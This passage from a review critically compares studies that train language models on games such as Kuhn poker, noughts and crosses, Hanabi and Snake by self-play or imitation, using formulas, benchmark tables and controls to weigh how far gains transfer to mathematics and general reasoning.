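
### One model in both seats

Liu and colleagues trained without an imitation stage. One model played as both the first and second player, and only the final result earned a reward. Each training run had 400 steps, with 128 samples of play per step. For the smallest models, a run took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

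Unlike SPAG, the method also learns from lost games. To keep this stable, it uses what Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation. This is a version of the baseline b from the usual R − b formula, with a separate running average of past results for each seat in each game. After each game, the program updates the average for a seat and then subtracts it from the result:

new b = α × old b + (1 − α) × R

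A = R − new b

Here R is the result for that seat, and A, the advantage, is the strength of the update to the model's weights. α controls how slowly the average changes, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.95. At that setting, a result counts half as much after about 14 more games.

Suppose the first seat has averaged 0.4 and its player wins. The average becomes 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43, and the win earns an advantage of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the player loses instead, the average falls to 0.33 and the advantage is −1.33. (Since the program updates b first, A always comes to 0.95 times the gap between the result and the old average.)

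The averages have to be separate because, as Li and colleagues note, results averaged over both seats of a zero-sum game are always zero. A single shared average would therefore stay close to zero and would not correct for the advantage of moving first, however large that advantage was.

A running average can also follow changes in that advantage, which a fixed correction could not. In a run on all three games, the first player won 42.7 percent of self-play games before training and 62.4 percent at the end. Ignoring draws, the first player's average result rose from about −0.15 to +0.25. The early disadvantage probably came from illegal moves, which lose the game, because the first player has the first chance to make one. Games lasted only 1.7 moves on average at the start and 9.6 by the end.

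Liu and colleagues report that when they removed the correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its reasoning traces shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing after some 200 steps, leaving little but the moves themselves. The model would then have no habit of reasoning to carry over to mathematics.

The researchers attribute the shorter reasoning to noisy updates. Each seat brings some undeserved credit or blame, which would cancel out over a very large number of games but does not over the 128 samples in one step. It is less clear why noise would shorten the reasoning instead of just making it worse. Perhaps these games are easy enough to play passably without much thought, so a model that drifts towards short answers loses little and gets no reward for going back.

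Some shortening of the reasoning is healthy. With the correction in place, the model's reasoning fell from an average of 4,061 tokens per turn before training to 1,609 at step 128, then rose to 2,032 by the end. Over the whole run, its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three games rose from 12.5 to 67.4 percent.

### Scores on the eight tests

The table gives each model's average on the eight tests before training and after self-play on all three games. It also includes a control, another copy of the model trained to imitate 25,000 of a stronger model's winning games.

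| Model | Kind | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Post-trained | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

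For the smallest model, chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the advantage over the imitation control. Liu and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds, and its scores averaged 44.5, with a spread of 0.5. Three runs of the imitation control averaged 39.6, with a spread of 0.4.

That model improved about as much outside mathematics as within it. Its average rose by 10.5 points on the six mathematics tests and by 10.4 on the two general ones, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Its smallest gain in mathematics was on MATH-500, from 73.4 to 78.2, and its largest was on AMC23, from 42.4 to 61.6, or nearly eight more correct answers out of 40.

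Scores on such small tests should be interpreted cautiously, even with repeated runs. In the June 2025 version, the untrained model scored 50.0 on AMC23 and the poker-trained model 57.5, a gain of 7.5 points. The revised version, which averages 32 attempts, reports 42.4 and 61.2, a gain of 18.8. *Stratagem* later reported a re-run with the official code that scored 45 on this test, below its base model score of 50. The poker-trained model's average gain across eight tests changed much less between versions, from 8.7 points to 9.4.

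The 4B model also improved when it practised only one game. Its average was 43.4 after poker, 41.3 after noughts and crosses, and 40.0 after negotiation.

In the table, base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while post-trained models gained 2 or less. Liu and colleagues also trained a sixth model, the post-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The scores they list for it average 74.3 before self-play and 75.3 after, though the averages they print imply a gain slightly larger than 1 point.

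Strong models may gain less because they have less room to improve. This could explain the result for DeepSeek's model, but not for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started lower than any of the base models and still gained only 2 points. Another explanation is that base models have never had to reason at length and finish with a clearly marked answer. Reinforcement learning on almost any task with a checkable result might teach them to do this, while post-trained models have already learned it.

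One of Liu and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this within a single model. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average score from 34.0 to 46.0. Self-play on the three games then added only about 2 points, compared with 10.5 when the base model played the same games without the mathematics training. Roughly four fifths of the benefit from the games therefore seems to overlap with the benefit from the mathematics problems.

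This overlap could mean that training on games builds real mathematical reasoning, or that both kinds of training fix the same basic faults in a base model. Liu and colleagues describe self-play as strengthening reasoning patterns that pretrained models already have.

### What the controls rule out

For the imitation control, Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, played the three games against itself, and the smaller models learned to reproduce the winners' reasoning and moves. Imitation worked less well than self-play for all five models in the table, which suggests that reading and writing good game play is not all that matters. Training the 4B model on 52,000 games instead of 25,000 left its average at 39.7.

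Imitation produced 5.7 of the 4B model's 10.5-point gain and nearly two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.2 of Octothinker's 8.0 points. Some of the gain from imitation may have little to do with games. Qwen3-32B writes orderly reasoning whatever the task, and a base model that copies 25,000 examples will pick up that style along with the moves.

Imitation lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 2.1 points, while self-play raised it slightly. Self-play trains a model on its own text, so it doesn't have to replace the model's way of reasoning with another model's. This may be an advantage for models that already reason well.

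The second set of controls replaced the copy with a different opponent. These runs used only Kuhn poker and kept the same settings and number of steps. Two of the opponents, the intermediate-strength Mistral-Small-3 and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were language models that did not learn during training.

| Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on Kuhn poker | Six mathematics tests | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | All eight |
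|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.4 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| Self-play | 42.0 | 37.0 | 57.7 | 43.4 |
| Against Gemini | 29.4 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 33.4 |
| Against Mistral | 26.3 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Imitation of poker games | 36.3 | 33.0 | 48.8 | 37.4 |

The most informative controls in the study are the models that played against Gemini and Mistral. They played the same game, in the same format, for the same kind of reward, but got worse at mathematics. Practice at writing out reasoning and marking a final move was therefore not enough to produce the gain in mathematics. The result also partly addresses the worry that Qwen models improve after almost any reinforcement learning, even with random rewards, because these two runs lowered a Qwen model's average score.

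Self-play's lead over training against Gemini was 12.6 points in mathematics, but only 2.2 on MMLU-Pro and 1.7 on GPQA. Training against Gemini raised the model's MMLU-Pro score by 8.3 points even though its mathematics declined. Most of the apparent transfer to science and general knowledge therefore also occurred in a run that otherwise failed, and it probably reflects better-presented answers.

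Liu and colleagues think that the models learned to exploit their fixed opponents instead of learning to reason better. In the run against Gemini, the win rate rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384.

Those figures also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models facing fixed opponents may have had fewer useful games to learn from, as well as less varied ones. A model that always loses learns almost nothing, because its running average falls towards −1 and each new loss then has an advantage near zero. Self-play avoids this from the start, since one of the two copies wins nearly every game. Training against a fixed opponent that the model could beat about half the time from the beginning would help to separate the two explanations.

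Training collapsed against a third opponent, which chose legal moves at random. Although this opponent played weakly, it never made an illegal move, so the model could win only by making a legal move on every turn, in exactly the right format. A model that gets the format right 60 percent of the time early in training would get through five turns without an error only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). Language-model opponents sometimes make illegal moves, which gives the model some early wins, and a copy of the model makes illegal moves as often as the model does.

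The random-opponent experiment therefore provides little evidence about transfer. The model never learned to play, so the experiment can't show whether beating weak opponents would improve its mathematics. It also doesn't replace a control in which the model plays normal games for random rewards, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

### The missing comparison

None of these controls trains the model on something other than games for the same time and with the same reinforcement learning. Word puzzles or small logic problems would work, as long as a program could check the answers and the model had to write out its reasoning first. If they also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 10 points, games would be one useful exercise among many, and the gain would not depend on the bluffing and forward planning in them.

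SPIRAL has no training run that shows how much a base model would gain from reinforcement learning in general. The closest is a run on 12,000 mathematics problems, which averaged 46.0 across eight tests, against 44.5 for the run on three games. That 1.5-point gap is remarkably small, given that six of the eight tests are in mathematics. On those six alone, the games-trained model was 1.8 points behind.

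Li and colleagues also compared imitation of play in SPIRAL's three games with imitation of non-game reasoning from the same teacher. The model scored 60.6 after training on those three games alone and 60.8 after training on the non-game text, so the games were no better than ordinary reasoning text as material to imitate. Self-play might still make better use of the games, since it beat imitation in every model that Liu and colleagues tested, but showing this would require comparing it with an equally long run of reinforcement learning on non-game problems.

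## Repeats with other methods, models and visual games

Liu and colleagues' largest gains came from base models and from one group's code and tests. Several other groups have since tried game training. One worked with a model that could already reason at length, another re-ran Liu and colleagues' code and then changed the reward, and two more used games with pictures. All report some transfer, but most of the gains are smaller, and some seem to depend on how the researchers ran the tests.

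### Credit for each turn

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B, the post-trained version of the Qwen3-4B-Base model used in SPIRAL. They kept SPIRAL's Kuhn poker and noughts and crosses but replaced its trading game with Mini Hanabi, a small version of a cooperative card game.

Mini Hanabi has eight cards, each numbered 1 or 2, in two colours. The two players hold three cards each and see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to lay down a 1 and then a 2 in each colour. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a shared token to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Each correctly played card earns both players a point, up to four. To do well, a player has to work out why the partner chose a particular hint.

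In SPIRAL, every turn a player takes in a game gets the same advantage, which depends only on the final result. In Hanabi, however, points arrive during the game, so Yuan and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each turn:

R_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K

A_k = R_k − average R for that seat

Here r_k is the reward on turn k, and K is the player's last turn. R_k is the total reward the player receives from turn k onwards. The average covers all such totals for the same seat in the same game.

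Suppose a player's three turns bring rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and the average total is 1.2. The totals from each turn to the end of the game are 2, 1 and 1, so the advantages are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The second turn gets no credit for the point scored before it, which is the purpose of the method. But the third turn has a negative advantage even though it scored a point, because late turns have less of the game left to earn from and the average isn't adjusted for this.

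In noughts and crosses, only the last move decides the reward. The totals differ between turns only because of two terms that Yuan and colleagues added in all three games. One gives a small reward for a correctly formatted move and deducts 10 points for a badly formatted one, which also ends the game. The other favours short responses. Both could affect test scores without improving reasoning.

### One model working alone

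Yuan and colleagues used four of the tests in SPIRAL and three others: GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems with five possible answers) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). The table compares the untrained model with two game-trained copies, one trained with SPIRAL's method. The last column gives the untrained model's scores when several copies of it debated each question.

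| Test | Untrained, alone | After Yuan and colleagues' games, alone | After SPIRAL, alone | Untrained, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| AQUA-RAT | 39.8 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| AIME24 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AMC23 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 87.4 |
| GPQA | 39.4 | 34.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
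| Average | 60.74 | 62.79 | 63.75 | 72.45 |

The average score across the seven tests rose by 2.05 points after training on the three games, and AQUA-RAT accounted for about 1.7 of those points. Scores on the other six tests rose by less than half a point on average. AIME24 fell by one question out of 30 and GPQA by nine out of 198. Neither drop means much, because the standard error of a single score is about 9 points on AIME24 and 3.5 on GPQA.

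The rise on AQUA-RAT is harder to attribute to chance. The model gained 12.2 points, and with 254 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points. But the untrained model scored 80.7 there in debate, so it could already solve most of these problems. Debate can correct mistakes, but here it added only about 1 point on GSM8K and nothing on GPQA. It added 30 points or more on only two tests, AQUA-RAT and MMLU-STEM, which are both multiple-choice.

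Yuan and colleagues also used different marking programs for single models and for groups. The most likely explanation, though an inference, is that the program for single models often failed to recognise which option the untrained model had chosen. Training that heavily penalises badly formatted moves could have fixed some of these failures. Shorter answers may have helped too, because the researchers cut off every response at 8,192 tokens.

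The SPIRAL-trained copy did slightly better on average than Yuan and colleagues' own model. Its 3-point gain came entirely from AQUA-RAT and four more correct answers on AMC23. These results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models gain little from games, but they can't confirm the larger gains in base models, since Yuan and colleagues did not train a base model.

### Several models working together

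Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in groups of models. They tested two existing systems in which copies of a model talk to one another before answering. In MAD, two copies argue for different answers in front of a judge, while in AutoGen the copies cooperate on a solution.

Game training raised Qwen3-4B's average by 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. The SPIRAL-trained copy gained about 1 point in each. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. The four gains together are more persuasive than any one alone, although all come from the same seven tests.

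The smallest tests again account for much of the average gain. In AutoGen, the 4B model correctly answered three more questions on AIME24 and two more on AMC23, and these five answers account for over two thirds of its average gain. In debate, its largest gain was on GPQA, where its correct answers rose from 75 to 90 out of 198. This is a gain of 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 5 if the two scores are treated as independent.

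Some of the benefit may come from handling the conversation better. Yuan and colleagues sorted the 4B model's errors in debate on GPQA and found that, after game training, errors in which copies ignored each other or drifted away from the question were 11.5 percentage points less common. Faults such as bad formatting and repetition were about 7 points less common. In AutoGen, the 8B model scored 88.8 on MATH-500 before game training and 94.4 after it. The untrained 4B model scored 93.4. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so some of its errors before training probably arose in the exchange between copies. Learning to follow a conversation is useful and counts as transfer, but it is different from becoming better at mathematics.

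Yuan and colleagues argue that cooperative games specifically help models cooperate. In AutoGen, the 4B model averaged 82.15 after training on all three games and 80.34 without Hanabi, a cooperative game. But a copy that played only Kuhn poker, which is purely competitive, averaged 81.54, the same as a copy that played only Hanabi. The link between cooperative games and cooperative work is therefore uncertain. The study also has no control model trained for as long on something other than games.

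### Rewarding abstract reasoning

*Stratagem* returns to Qwen3-4B-Base and SPIRAL's three games but changes what the model learns from. GPT-4, a stronger model, reads a sample of the games and scores the reasoning in two ways. The first score, φ, measures how far the reasoning could apply outside the game. A player who folds because a bet usually means a strong hand gets a low score, and one who lists the possible cases and compares their expected values gets a high one. The second, ψ, measures whether the reasoning develops over the course of the game. The advantage then becomes:

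A = (A_game × φ) + (0.2 × ψ)

A_game is SPIRAL's ordinary advantage. φ ranges from 0 to 1 and combines scores for abstract concepts, clear structure and general principles. ψ ranges from −1 to 1 and combines scores for deeper analysis, adaptation to the opponent and logical consistency.

Suppose a win has an ordinary advantage of 0.6. If φ is 0.85 and ψ is 0.75, the new advantage is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.66. If the player won by a rule of thumb and both scores are 0, the new advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the win.

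Losses work the same way. If a loss has an ordinary advantage of −1.4, the player with abstract reasoning gets −1.04 and the one with the rule of thumb gets 0. The first score therefore makes the model learn mostly from games with abstract reasoning, whether won or lost, so abstract reasoning becomes more common only if it tends to lead to wins. The second score rewards or punishes the reasoning directly.

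The training did make the model's reasoning in games more abstract. Five annotators rated how abstract each trace was from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The untrained model averaged 2.48 and the *Stratagem* model 4.06. A SPIRAL-trained model, whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost, averaged 3.24.

GPT-4's scores cost only about $100 per training run, but they affect what can be concluded from the experiment. *Stratagem* instructs GPT-4 to judge whether the reasoning would be useful in other fields, such as mathematics and programming. The model being trained therefore receives a stronger model's opinion about what helps in mathematics, even though it sees no mathematics problems. *Stratagem* does not include a control that applies the same scoring to reasoning about something other than games.

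### A second run of SPIRAL

*Stratagem* includes a re-run of SPIRAL for comparison, using Liu and colleagues' published code. This is the closest thing to an independent repeat of the original experiment. The table shows the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used.

| Test | Base model | SPIRAL re-run | *Stratagem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME24 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
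| AIME25 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC23 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

The model gained an average of 4.4 points in the re-run, less than half of the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same model and games. Its score on AMC23 fell by two questions out of 40, or 5 points, which is within the standard error of 8 points and so is not evidence that the games did harm. Half of the overall gain came from Minerva Math, a collection of university-level science and mathematics problems. The MMLU-Pro score rose by 6.7 points, but it had risen more in Liu and colleagues' run against Gemini, in which mathematics scores fell. The 5.2-point gain on MATH-500 is a little less than twice its standard error.

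The re-run may have been much shorter than the original. Each *Stratagem* run took about 30 hours of processor time in total, compared with about 200 for Liu and colleagues' smallest models. The processors may differ in speed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The original result could therefore still hold, though the re-run's smaller gain suggests that the size of the gain depends on the training set-up.

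*Stratagem*'s method gained 10.3 points. Its final average of 43.3 is slightly below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues obtained without GPT-4's scores, so its lead over the re-run doesn't establish that the scores improve on a full-length SPIRAL run. The most striking gains are on the smallest tests. The "doubled" AIME24 score reflects a rise from three correct answers to six, and AIME25 rose from one to four. The 10.2-point gain on MATH-500 is much more reliable, at more than three times its standard error.

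The result is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the weight for ψ using these same tests. They tried five weights and kept 0.2, which scored best. The other four had average scores between 38.9 and 41.7, still above the re-run.

Both game-trained models also improved at programming. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the base model scored 67.9, the re-run 77.4 and the *Stratagem* model 77.9. Training with GPT-4's scores made almost no difference here, and the ordinary game reward was enough to produce the gain. There was no control model trained on other material, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain depended on games.

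*Stratagem* also includes results for a post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its method beat SPIRAL on all five tests, by 2.8 points on MATH-500 and by larger margins on AIME24 (two questions) and AMC23 (three questions). But the paper gives no scores for the model before game training, so the transfer gain is unknown.

### Snake and rotating objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a post-trained vision-language model that can take in pictures as well as text. They trained it on two visual tasks, with no mathematics problems.

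In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and a snake dies if it hits a wall, the other snake or itself. A small specialist agent first played many games to generate positions. For each of 36,000 positions, the language model received a picture of the board and a list of coordinates, wrote out its reasoning, and named the best and worst next moves. Each position was a separate question, so the model's answers did not affect the positions it saw later. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1.

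In the second task, Rotation, the model is given two pictures of the same object and must identify whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The task has no opponent and requires no planning, so it is closer to a spatial puzzle than to a strategic game.

The table shows the results of training on both tasks. It also includes MM-Eureka, a version of the same starting model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with pictures. The questions in CLEVR+ are about scenes of simple 3D objects and often involve some counting or arithmetic.

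| Type of test | Untrained | After Snake and Rotation | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| CLEVR+ | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| University-level subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| General visual ability | 72.4 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry. This lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 percent and the untrained model 45.6. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. It is more likely that MM-Eureka's answers were presented or read incorrectly. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka led 53.1 to 51.0.

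The mathematics scores are a fairer comparison, and the lead there is half a point on average. MathVista, one of the three tests in that average, has 1,000 questions and a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two models are effectively tied. This is still notable because only one of them was trained on mathematics. The large gain on CLEVR+ is less specific to game training than it looks, since MM-Eureka gained almost as much.

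Xie and colleagues also ran a control that SPIRAL lacks. They trained a copy of the model on the same Snake positions but picked the "correct" moves at random, so only the format reward gave a useful signal. Its scores barely changed in mathematics (47.5) and on CLEVR+ (55.4). Its geometry score rose by 2.7 points, compared with 10.2 after training with the right moves. Practice at the format was therefore not enough, and the model had to learn something about good moves. Another copy learned to imitate the right answers without reinforcement learning, and its mathematics score fell to 38.0. In SPIRAL, imitation usually helped, but less than reinforcement learning did.

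Part of the gain comes from hints that GPT-4o, another strong model, wrote for the training prompts. The Snake hints describe how to find the nearest apple by adding its horizontal and vertical distances. The Rotation hints cover coordinates, polar angles and rotation matrices (tables of numbers that describe a turn), and one worked example gets the direction of the turn wrong. The hints contain a good deal of mathematics, although Xie and colleagues describe the training as free of equations and worked solutions.

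When the researchers removed the hints from Snake, the mathematics score fell from 49.4 to 48.0, just 0.3 points above the untrained model's. Removing them from Rotation lowered the score only from 49.3 to 48.9. Snake helped most with problems about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped most with angles and lengths. The researchers attribute this to the skills each game requires, but the pattern also matches the content of the hints.

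The model's average over a broad set of general visual tests fell by only 0.2 points. The other models for which Xie and colleagues give a full average were all trained on reasoning problems, and they lost between 0.6 and 5 points. The largest drop was on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 95.7 to 92.7. Game training can also prepare a model for mathematics practice. A copy that trained on the two games and then on about 12,000 mathematics problems averaged 51.5 in mathematics, compared with 50.1 for MM-Eureka. That copy had more training in total, so the comparison doesn't show that games were the best use of the extra time.

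### Questions about games

Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Code2Logic*, moved further from actual play. They had language models help write the code for 30 games, then used the code to generate about 140,000 questions with known answers. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, a typical question shows the grid and a list of moves, and the model must work out where the player will end up. Each question stands alone, so the model never plays a game from beginning to end.

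The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four vision-language models on these questions, then tested them on seven general benchmarks, several of them in mathematics. The average gains were small, between 1.0 and 2.3 points, but 26 of the 28 individual scores rose. The models came from three families, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Qwen models. On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, three models improved slightly and the fourth fell by 0.1 points, so there was no sign of a general loss.

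Tong and colleagues also made a comparison missing from SPIRAL, between training on games and training on mathematics problems by the same method. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on either 5,000 game questions or 8,000 problems from one of two other collections, one covering geometry and the other covering geometry and functions. The game questions raised the average by 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 and 1.6 for the other collections. On the three mathematics tests alone, the gains were 3.0 points for games and 2.6 and 2.1 for the others.

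Game questions were therefore at least as useful as these mathematics problems, even with fewer examples. But their average lead was less than a point, and Tong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the lead may be within the normal variation between runs. Geometry training also produced a gain around four fifths as large. The result supports games as a good source of practice material, but gives little evidence that they teach something other problems can't.

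Unlike these two visual studies, *Vision-Zero* (2025) used self-play, alternating it with reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. It reports gains in reasoning, chart reading and other visual tasks.

### Comparing the studies

The table below gives each study's average gain and its lead over the most useful comparison model. The gains come from different tests, so a method with a larger number isn't necessarily better. The comparison model practised something other than games only in the last two rows, where the lead is less than a point.

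| Study | Starting model | Games | Comparison model | Gain | Lead over comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, negotiation | Imitation of game play | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| SPIRAL re-run in *Stratagem* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same three | None | 4.4 | – |
| *Stratagem* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same three, with GPT-4's scores | SPIRAL re-run | 10.3 | 5.8 |
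| Yuan and colleagues, alone | Qwen3-4B | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, Mini Hanabi | SPIRAL on the same model | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, in debate | Qwen3-4B | Same three | SPIRAL on the same model | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, in AutoGen | Qwen3-4B | Same three | SPIRAL on the same model | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Snake, Rotation | Mathematics with pictures | 2.9 | 0.5 |
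| Tong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Questions about games | Geometry and function problems | 2.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

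## How the number and kind of games affect transfer

Most text-game experiments so far have used three games or fewer. If game training strengthens general habits of reasoning, a wider range of games should work better, because a trick that wins at poker is useless in most other games. Similarly, game-specialist agents that practised on more levels did better on new ones.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to enlarge a training collection: collecting more play in the same setting, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Li and colleagues varied the amount of play and the number of games separately, and compared games with other reasoning material.

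### How a model writes new games

Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the new games. A game program written entirely by a model might reward the wrong player or reveal hidden cards, so they let GPT-5 fill in only small parts of a fixed template. They made three templates from SPIRAL's three games: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading goods. In the card template, fixed code deals the cards, runs the betting and pays the winner. GPT-5 writes only the rule that decides which hand is stronger and the text that explains this rule to the players.

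In one of the new card games, the player whose cards come closest to a target sum without exceeding it wins. In a new grid game, one player tries to connect top to bottom and the other left to right. One of the trading games gives a bonus for each complete set of goods.

A program then tests each game by replaying it from the same random starting point with one thing changed. For example, it swaps one player's hidden cards and checks that the other player still sees exactly the same text. These tests miss some mistakes, such as a game that always names the loser as the winner. To catch these, a different model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the same description without seeing the first, and any disagreement about a result rules the game out. Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in the three original games. Together, the replay tests and the comparison caught all of them, but only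 the comparison caught the reversed winners.

GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 75 passed the replay tests and 26 entered the collection. The listed rejections account for only a few of the 49 games that passed but were left out, so it is unclear how the researchers chose the 26. They added SPIRAL's three games, for a total of 29 families, and expanded these into 336 variants. Because 173 of the variants change only the symbols or wording, the number of families is a better measure of variety.

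### Imitation, then self-play

Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model improves through self-play.

A large collection makes self-play harder, because most of its hundreds of variants come up too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore combine results from the current batch with a prediction based on similar games:

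b = (n × m + κ × p) ÷ (n + κ)

A = R − b − 0.5 × V

Here m is the average result for the same seat in n other plays of the game, p is the prediction, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. V is an estimate of how good the player's position already is, from −1 to 1. As before, R is the result and A is the advantage.

Suppose the prediction is 0.1 and four other plays ended in three wins and a loss, so m is 0.5. With κ set to 4, as in the main runs, b is 0.3. A move that leads to a win from a good position (V = 0.4) has an advantage of 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. From a bad position (V = −0.4), the advantage would be 0.9, so the model gets more credit for a win when its position was worse.

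The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The middle four columns show results from imitating the same teacher on different material. The last column shows results from adding self-play to imitating the teacher on the 29 families.

| Model | Before | Moves without reasoning | Non-game reasoning | SPIRAL's three games | 29 game families | With self-play |
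|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 of them from imitating a stronger model's reasoning about games. Imitating the same model's reasoning about other subjects helped nearly as much. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning how the stronger model reasons, and the subject of the reasoning makes little difference to the average.

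The copy that imitated only the moves finished 16.7 points below its starting score. It had learned to answer immediately, and on the 13 tests it gave an answer within the first 32 characters of its response 99.9 percent of the time. Training on bare moves can therefore stop a model from reasoning before it answers, but this result doesn't show how much the content of the games contributes when the training examples include reasoning.

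Self-play added 2.4 and 2.8 points for the two Qwen models but less than 1 point for the other two, which are post-trained. These gains may be slightly overstated because Li and colleagues chose which saved version of each self-play model to report but always used the final version of each imitation model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, at least, every saved version they tested was better than the starting point.

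More games did not automatically make self-play more effective. With SPIRAL's running averages, self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the scores of GLM-4-9B and Mistral-Nemo. One clear advantage of a wider collection is that the model takes longer to exhaust it. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's self-play games that ended in a draw rose from 7 to 25 percent. Two competent players almost always draw at noughts and crosses, and they learn little from those draws. On the new games, with the new method, the share of draws fell from 7 to 5 percent.

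Like SPIRAL, the self-play stage was not compared with reinforcement learning on non-game problems, so further training on any task with checkable results might have added the same 2.4 points.

### More games or more play

Li and colleagues tested variety by changing the number of game families while holding the amount of imitated play constant. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between four and eight. They repeated this with three random selections of games, so the rise is unlikely to depend on one lucky selection.

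They then kept all 29 families and varied the amount of play. The average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 trajectories, each recording one player's side of a game, and then stayed flat as more were added. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that variety matters, at least for imitation.

Some of the smaller differences are hard to interpret. The 23-family models averaged a point more than the main model trained on all 29, so a gap of that size may come from chance or details of the set-up. The main model's lead over training on non-game material was only 1.7 points. Training on SPIRAL's three games scored 60.6, above the average for four families, so which games a model sees matters as well as how many. The researchers did not vary the range of non-game problems, which might have shown the same benefit from variety.

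The wider collection also improved play. On 54 game variants absent from both models' training, the self-play model trained on the new games won 63 percent of its best-of-three matches against one trained on SPIRAL's games. This is near transfer, and the comparison favours the winner because its training included other variants of the same games, while its opponent's covered only three game families.

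### Which skills improved

The 13 tests fall into four groups. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation alone:

| Skill | Before | Non-game reasoning | SPIRAL's three games | 29 game families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Knowledge | 42.9 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 54.9 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 83.4 |
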